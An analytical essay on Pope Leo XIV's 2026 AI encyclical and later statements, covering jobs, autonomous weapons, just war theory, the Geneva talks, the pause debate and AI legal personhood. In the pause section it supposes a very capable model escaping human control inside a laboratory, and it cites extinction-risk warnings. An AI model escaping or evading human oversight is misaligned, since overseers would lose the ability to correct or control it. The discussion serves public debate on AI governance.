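Economists have a standard objection to protecting jobs. Suppose software lets 40 claims handlers do the work of 100. If the law makes the insurer keep all 100, its customers pay more than they need to, and 60 people stay in jobs that are no longer needed when they could be producing something else. Across an economy, this slows income growth, including for the poor. Such laws can also make employers reluctant to hire, because they know it will be hard to cut staff later.

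The economists' objection applies less to Leo XIV's proposals than it would to a ban on redundancies. Leo accepts part of their point in ¶156, since retraining only makes sense if people are going to change jobs. Denmark has long combined fairly easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and training, which protects workers more than it protects particular jobs.

He also has a reply in ¶149. If work is more than income, a rise in average income does not settle whether a change was good for the people who lost their work. The gains can also be slow to arrive. In Britain, output per worker grew much faster than wages in the early nineteenth century, and a weaver who lost her living in 1820 gained little from what her grandchildren would earn. Still, the economists are right that delay also harms people, such as patients who could have had cheaper care. "Protection of jobs" could mean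 either keeping positions or looking after the people in them, and only the second can be defended well against the economists' objection.

### Weapons and the decision to kill

Governments need soldiers somewhat as employers need workers. A ruler who sends thousands of people to fight has to persuade them and their families that the war is worth it. Replacing soldiers with machines removes some of that restraint, which is one reason to believe Leo XIV's claim that AI makes war easier to start. He saw this as part of a wider "normalization of war" (¶188–192). He wrote that states had made peace the centre of the international order after 1945, but were now reviving war as an instrument of politics while the principles that used to limit it wore away. The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* notes that he did not refer to any specific conflict.

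In ¶197 Leo XIV wrote that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, are "less subject to human control". He thought this conflicted with the principle that force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

The claim is plausible but incomplete. Cheap drones also help a small country defend itself against a large one, as Ukraine has done against Russia. An aggressor who expects heavy losses may decide not to invade. Whether AI causes more wars depends partly on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and this balance could change with each new weapon.

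Leo XIV's rule in ¶198 is more definite and forbids people to entrust lethal or irreversible decisions to machines. The word "irreversible" extends the rule beyond killing, for instance to a cyberattack that permanently destroys a city's water system. The reason is again that a machine cannot answer for what it does.

He then asked for "concrete criteria" in place of "a generic type of ethics" (¶199). Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on people who cannot defend themselves. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, the theologian Tobias Winright was unsure what Leo XIV meant by "generic." He could see the problem if it meant vague, but if it meant universal, he argued, military ethics and international law already contain a universal ethic with criteria of exactly this kind.

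An army might use software that combines drone video, phone locations and records of past attacks to list buildings where it estimates that enemy fighters live. An officer might then approve or reject each recommendation on a screen, usually within ten seconds. At that pace, she could review a thousand targets in under three hours. If the software were wrong in one case out of twenty, fifty of those targets would be mistakes.

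A human being decides on each attack, so this is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Under ¶198, though, the army has to ask whether the officer really decides. If she sees only an address and a score, and her commander reprimands her for working slowly, she has no basis for rejecting the software's recommendation and a good reason to accept it. In that case, the army has entrusted the decision to the software and left her to take the blame. The army can check for this by counting how often officers reject recommendations and by inserting some false ones to see whether they notice.

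The rule about non-combatants is even harder to meet in ten seconds. The fighter may have given his phone to his sister, or a family may be sheltering on the floor below. The officer would need to know who else is in the building and how the software identified the target, and have time to ask for another look. Leo XIV's last-resort principle mainly concerns going to war, but it also gives her reason to ask whether soldiers could capture the man instead.

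Officers working without the software may well kill the wrong people too, and a well-tested program may confuse a farmer with a fighter less often than a tired human does. An army should want the more accurate information. That supports using the software to advise an officer who has time to think, but not using her signature to make a machine's decision look human.

### Is just war theory "outdated"?

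Those criteria for targets come from just war theory, which Leo XIV had, surprisingly, called "now outdated" a few paragraphs earlier (¶192). Just war theory is a set of conditions for deciding when and how a government may use force. Augustine developed it in the fifth century and Thomas Aquinas systematised it in the thirteenth. Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, lists the conditions given in the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. They include a just cause, a legitimate authority, a reasonable chance of success, the use of force only as a last resort and in proportion, and the protection of non-combatants.

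The sentence appeared during a political argument. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Leo XIV had strongly condemned war. On 14 April Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, cited the "more than 1000-year tradition of just war theory" against him and advised him to be careful when talking about theology, according to Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, sided with Vance. Six weeks later the pope wrote that people had too often used the theory to justify any kind of war. He made an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", and recommended dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as better tools.

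Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares ‘just war’ theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026) reported that Leo had upended a long-standing teaching. Pax Christi USA (2026), a Catholic peace group, was delighted and suggested that readers insert a "mind blown" meme. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* criticized the encyclical's sentence on just war as a step away from almost two millennia of Church history and from the Augustinian tradition of the pope's own religious order. It said that Catholics should receive an encyclical with reverence, but that those with concerns are obliged to express them.

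Winright thinks both the delight and the alarm rest on a misreading. The Catechism's conditions for legitimate defence are the traditional just war conditions, so keeping the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense" keeps them too. He also found the conditions throughout the encyclical, in the passages on last resort, proportionality and non-combatants. The philosopher Edward Feser, whose reading Winright quotes, takes "outdated" to refer to any use of the theory to permit war for purposes other than defence. Anna Rowlands, who had spoken at the encyclical's presentation, said it "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory and puts it in a wider context of building peace. In Catholic Outlook's *The “Just War” and the Recent Popes*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro described the change as "maturation" rather than "a rupture".

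These readings fit most of the text, but Leo XIV made them slightly harder to defend in early June, when he told journalists that the theory came from centuries when people could not imagine today's weapons. He was objecting to the theory's age as well as its abuse, which is why Winright dislikes the word "outdated". He borrows the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray's reply that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people break them. Winright concludes that if politicians misuse the theory's conditions, the Church should teach those conditions more rigorously.

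Leo XIV probably stopped treating just war theory as a way to approve wars and kept its conditions as limits on defence. At least one case remains hard under this reading: a country that sends troops to stop a genocide abroad is defending others, not itself. In 2000 John Paul II wrote that when peaceful means fail to protect a population from an unjust aggressor, it can be obligatory to disarm the aggressor by force. If "strictest sense" rules this out, Leo XIV has made a large change in one subordinate clause. If it does not, governments still need the old conditions to decide when to intervene.

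### Human control and the Geneva talks

Leo XIV's rule in ¶198 depends on states adopting it, and they had a chance to start in November 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November. They make decisions by consensus. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

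Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its contents or whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

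*Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports humanitarian groups' warnings that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. On 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), addressed the UN Security Council. According to the ICRC's summary (2026), she demanded that no weapon or technology put fighting "beyond the limits of human control". Her position is close to Leo XIV's but does not rest on his theology.

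Even a successful treaty might not apply to the officer who has ten seconds to decide on each target, if it covered only weapons that attack without human approval. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, seems to have had such cases in mind when, according to Løvold, she complained after the conference about "AI in the targeting cycle". To satisfy ¶198, governments would have to agree on how much time and information a person needs before her approval counts as a decision.

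The states that want binding rules could also negotiate a separate treaty without waiting for consensus, as governments did in the 1990s after failing to get a ban on anti-personnel landmines under the same convention. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without some of the countries best able to build them.

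## What Leo XIV has said and done since the encyclical

Four months before the weapons talks, the Holy See sent a message to the UN's AI for Good summit, also in Geneva, which ended on 10 July 2026. Cardinal Parolin signed it on Leo XIV's behalf, as he had the year before. He assured the summit of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" at an "epochal turning point", according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. He added that the encyclical came from listening to engineers, politicians, parents and teachers, and from troubling accounts of misused algorithms. In the passages the Herald quotes, Parolin asked for less than in 2025, when he called for regulation and coordinated global governance.

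From 14 to 16 July, Nobel laureates and scholars met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, to discuss AI and nuclear disarmament. According to Adibuah (2026), in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*, the encyclical prompted the meeting. Leo XIV had compared AI with nuclear energy in May.

### Algorithms and "economic colonialism"

The International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic officeholders from many countries, chose AI as the theme of its 2026 meeting. In *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) told its members on 21 August that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy and make the use of new technologies transparent. He also repeated the demand in ¶106 for independent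 oversight and "a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility".

In the part that made headlines, Leo XIV saw "a subtle form of domination" where algorithms decide who is seen and who stays invisible, where platforms shape public debate without answering to anyone, and where companies put optimization ahead of their workers' dignity.

Suppose a cook sells lunches through a delivery app and loses half her orders when the company changes its ranking algorithm. The company has power over her living even though it has not threatened her or told her what to do, and she cannot find out why it used that power or ask anyone to reconsider. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, call this domination even if the company treats her well, because she depends on its goodwill.

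Earlier in the address, Leo XIV had made a similar point about countries, warning that poorer nations could come to rely on wealthier ones for AI and that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". For instance, a health ministry might run its rural clinics on a foreign company's model and have no alternative when the company triples the price.

Leo XIII argued that a worker's consent does not make a starvation wage just, and the same reasoning applies to the ministry's contract, even if the ministry signed it freely. Its patients may still be better off with the model than with no doctor at all, which is a reason to give poor countries better terms, or models they can run on their own computers, rather than to keep foreign AI out.

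Leo XIV cited paragraphs of the encyclical for both warnings, so neither was new. He cited none when he said AI could erode the family by treating relationships as data, exposing young people to content that "distorts desire", and making family incomes less secure. Christopher Hale, a political consultant who writes a newsletter about the pope, said popes often highlight parts of an encyclical over the following months because "no one reads a 200-page encyclical" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

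### The September debate on a pause

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that drew more than 170 million views. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. The same month Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Warnings like these helped set off a public argument about whether companies should pause, that is, stop training more capable models for a time while people keep using the existing ones.

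President Trump answered on 14 September that there was a "sick conspiracy against AI and data centres" and that China was benefiting from it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two days later Parolin told an audience at the Italian Parliament that the future of humanity was at stake. He worried that some countries wanted to "go it alone", and asked everyone involved to "stop and genuinely reflect" on the consequences of AI. He went on to ask for common rules, so he seems to have meant that people should stop and think, rather than that AI development should pause. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reports both men's remarks, along with Coxon's.

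In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, published in the Jesuit magazine America on the day Parolin spoke, Wysocki (2026) wrote that Leo XIV was talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". The encyclical supports this only loosely. In ¶106 Leo XIV accepted that adoption may need to slow down where institutions cannot keep up. A hospital could follow ¶106 by waiting a year to use diagnostic software, until its doctors can check the results, but the developer could train a model ten times as large in the meantime. If the danger is that a very capable model escapes human control, it may arise inside the laboratory before any hospital decides whether to buy the product.

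A campaigner for a pause could reasonably extend the argument and say that if weak institutions are a reason to delay using AI, they are also a reason to delay building AI that those institutions could not control. Leo XIV did not take that step in the encyclical or in his next message. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, delivered the message in Rome to AI4Peace, a conference held from 20 to 22 September on using AI to prevent conflicts. The pope hoped for a "renewed and widespread commitment" to putting innovation at the service of the common good, and wanted advances in AI to draw on "wisdom and charity" as well as scientific expertise, aims that few people on any side of the September debate would have opposed.

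He said more on 28 September, on the flight home from a four-day visit to France, when a journalist asked whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity. He replied that he was not "in panic mode" and slept at night, according to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026). But he thought people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He said some people had called these concerns "fake news", and he disagreed. He also did not believe the experts were after money or some other benefit.

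With that last remark, Leo XIV rejected the common claim that warnings about extinction are a form of advertising. According to this claim, a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and strict rules might keep smaller competitors out. He named no one, but Euronews' *Nuovo richiamo del Papa sull'intelligenza artificiale e a Trump* (2026) took the remark as aimed at Trump, who calls the fears a hoax by his opponents.

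He also mentioned the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. The pope had just read that this executive claimed to have found a way to build guardrails into AI, and pointed out that "he's the same one" who wants no government regulation. The two positions are consistent if the guardrails work, since they might then make regulation unnecessary, but the public would have to take the company's word that they work.

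When a reporter asked what the United States and China should do, Leo XIV named neither country. He said it would be irresponsible to "close our eyes", and he hoped that political leaders, AI companies and social organisations would sit down together. He wanted to ensure that AI never reaches a point "where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He was "relatively optimistic" about this because enough people were seriously interested, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). But he also said in the same answer that "we can't just sit back", as quoted in Dulle's *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026).

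Levin had found no explicit mention of catastrophic risk in the encyclical, the omission that AI safety researchers had most regretted. The pope's answer therefore went further than the encyclical, but a reply to a journalist on an aeroplane has far less authority.

Leo XIV has therefore endorsed taking the risk of extinction seriously, regulating AI by law, and slowing its adoption where nobody can supervise it. He has not endorsed any estimate of how likely extinction is. He also did not ask companies to stop training more capable models, either in his reported answers on the plane or in his addresses of August, October and December.

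People who want a halt go much further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Supporters argue that a delay does some harm, but extinction cannot be undone. Opponents answer that a country that stops will lose to one that continues, and that a delay would also lead to deaths, for example if AI would have found a cure for a cancer.

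Leo XIV agrees more with the campaigners about how serious the danger is, but more with their opponents about whether to keep building AI. His proposal that leaders meet responds to the worry about rivals, because neither the United States nor China is likely to stop without some assurance that the other will too. But talks have no deadline, and he did not suggest what companies should do in the meantime.

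### The meeting of 30 October

A month later, on 30 October, the pope received participants at the Vatican from a conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute had organised with the Pontifical Academy for Life. They included members of the Vatican's AI commission, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

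In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) began by saying that his guests probably shared some unease about how AI was developing. He thought people could see the direction to take but were not doing enough to move forward. He then offered his guests five considerations.

He argued that the future of AI is "not pre-determined" and that human beings, because they make the technology, are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, when necessary, refusing some of its applications. He warned that people who treat AI as a race may look only at the finishing line and forget those left behind. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

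This was the closest he came to the institute's own position. In ¶98 of the encyclical, he wrote that developers poorly understand the systems they train. Together with the comparison, this implies that some of today's most powerful models may already be of the less valuable kind, which would be a good reason not to train stronger ones yet. Leo XIV did not draw this conclusion, and a company could accept everything he said and reply that it intends to make its models both powerful and reliable.

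### No rights for machines

"Machines are tools, not persons," Leo XIV went on, quoting ¶99, which says they have no body and feel no joy or pain. He concluded from this that giving AI systems rights or even legal personhood, as some people propose, could blur human responsibility and leave anyone harmed by a system facing "a faceless entity".

Legal personhood does not require a mind. Companies have it, which is why they can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law.

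Leo XIV's argument works well against this kind of proposal. An AI agent might manage a pensioner's savings and lose them through a careless trade. If the agent is the legal person responsible, the pensioner can sue it, but it may own nothing, while the firms that built and sold it keep their profits. A law could require every such agent to carry insurance, as many countries require of cars. That would help the pensioner get her money back, but the firms would still have less reason to be careful than if they had to pay her themselves.

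The argument is weaker against people who want rights for AI because it might suffer. Cruelty laws protect dogs, but a dog's owner is still liable if it bites someone. Similarly, a law against tormenting an AI system, if one can be tormented, need not shield its maker from lawsuits. To reject that kind of right, Leo XIV has to rely on the confident claim in ¶99 that AI systems feel nothing, which Olah had questioned in front of him in May.

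### Suspects, borders and weapons

Leo XIV next turned to decisions that people must never delegate. His examples were a person whose name goes on a "target list" or into a border control database, and who may then become "a mere data point". The Vatican's Italian version refers to a list of suspects instead, which suggests police work more than war. He asked for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

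His inclusion of freedom seems to widen the rule in ¶198, which covers lethal and irreversible decisions. If a border officer wrongly detains a traveller for a night, a court can at least partly put that right, so ¶198 might not apply, but the October rule does. But the October rule also requires less, because oversight allows software to make the first decision as long as a well-informed person can overrule it. He then encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

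His fourth consideration, on the common good, mostly restated the encyclical. He quoted ¶161, where he had written that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge. He asked that AI serve those in greatest need and not only a privileged few.

### Known principles and missing institutions

Leo XIV ended with what he called perhaps the most urgent challenge. "We already know many of the ethical principles" for AI, he said, but people now lack institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get "appropriate remedies for any harm caused" (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race*, 2026).

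He is right that the world has plenty of principles. The Rome Call alone has six, and companies have signed it since 2020 without giving anyone the power to check whether they follow it. But people often agree on a principle because it is vague. Both an American company and the Chinese government can say that AI should serve the common good, but they would disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Leo XIV had made much the same point in ¶107, where he worried about who chooses an AI system's values. An institution would have to settle such disputes as well as enforce what everyone already accepts.

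Suppose airport software mistakes a nurse for a wanted man's accomplice and she misses her sister's wedding. The institutions would add a shared standard for how many false matches the border agency may tolerate, an independent inspector to test the software against that standard, and a court or tribunal that could order the agency to correct her record and compensate her. A country with decent courts can do nearly all of this alone.

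It cannot do the same for a dangerous model that a company trains abroad. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators demand documents from developers and fine them, but only if they do business in Europe, and no worldwide body has similar powers. This gap is the strongest argument for Leo XIV's emphasis on international institutions. He did not say whether he wanted a new agency with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or closer cooperation between national regulators.

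The choice is hard for him in particular, because a world authority that decides which models anyone may train would hold the kind of concentrated power that he had compared to Babel. Subsidiarity points towards national regulators working to common standards, with an international body only for dangers that no country can handle alone. Such a system would be harder to abuse but slower, and a company could move to whichever country enforces the standards least.

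### The Nobel laureates

On 2 December, in *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*, Leo XIV (2026) asked Nobel Peace Prize winners to extend their work to the responsible development and use of AI. He hoped AI could become an instrument of peace instead of "division, domination, or violence". He did not repeat October's appeal for a weapons ban, although the Geneva conference had just ended badly, and he said nothing about institutions. He cited ¶100 of the encyclical, where he had called AI a valuable help that requires attention. Desmond had criticised that paragraph for being too favourable to chatbots.

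Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau and one of the summit's speakers, was much more alarmed than the pope. He said the day before that some experts see "up to a 20% risk that AI could destroy humanity". He especially feared that nuclear powers would use AI in their military operations and start a nuclear war by miscalculation. He called the encyclical "perhaps the most valuable warning and appeal", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026). The pope has not given a percentage of his own.

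### Citations and influence

Gerson is one of many people who have cited Leo XIV on AI. The Catholic Herald reported in July that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had engaged with the encyclical after its release. Examples of people acting differently because of it are much harder to find, and none of the coverage of these months traces a law, a treaty clause or a change to a company's products to the pope's words.

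Vice President Vance praised the encyclical in May, while others in the American administration dismissed its warning, according to Gioino. Vance's praise had no visible effect on policy. Trump had already repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and in September he was still arguing that AI companies needed no new controls. He was rejecting Leo XIV's position, but not necessarily replying to him, since the parts of his post that the Herald quotes do not mention the pope.

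The weapons talks are no better as evidence. Leo XIV made his appeal less than three weeks before the conference opened, and 98 states supported a binding instrument. But governments had been discussing these weapons under the same convention since 2014, and campaigners had been lobbying them for longer. Most of the 98 would probably have taken the same position whoever was pope. He also did not persuade the states that blocked a stronger result.

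Hale thinks the influence lies in public opinion. He told Gioino that Silicon Valley is used to people it can bargain with, whereas Leo XIV "cannot be bought off", and that religious language can make a left-wing criticism of the industry mainstream in the United States. This is plausible but hard to test. Hale's own example, the opposition to data centres, came from both left and right and can be explained without the pope, since people have their own reasons to object to a data centre near their homes. Surveys of the same Catholics' views on AI before and after the encyclical would be better evidence.

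The encyclical's demonstrable effects are mostly meetings. If Adibuah is right, it prompted the one at Castel Gandolfo, and Leo XIV said on the plane that many people from different fields had contacted the Vatican since its publication. In October, these contacts led AI safety researchers to meet with the Vatican's commission, which might one day influence what the Church asks of governments.

Some Catholic companies would like the commission to do more. Matthew Harvey Sanders runs Longbeard, which makes AI tools for Catholic teaching and has long sponsored Crux. He told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, that banning AI in the Church only drives people to personal accounts "that no one in the Church can see or shape". He worries about chatbots' false affection and about forgery. He also argues that "whoever owns a system decides what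 it will and won't say", which is close to Leo XIV's point in ¶107. He wants the commission to help create a benchmark that measures how faithful AI models are to Catholic teaching. That would be a concrete result, but it would also benefit Longbeard, whose products would probably score well.
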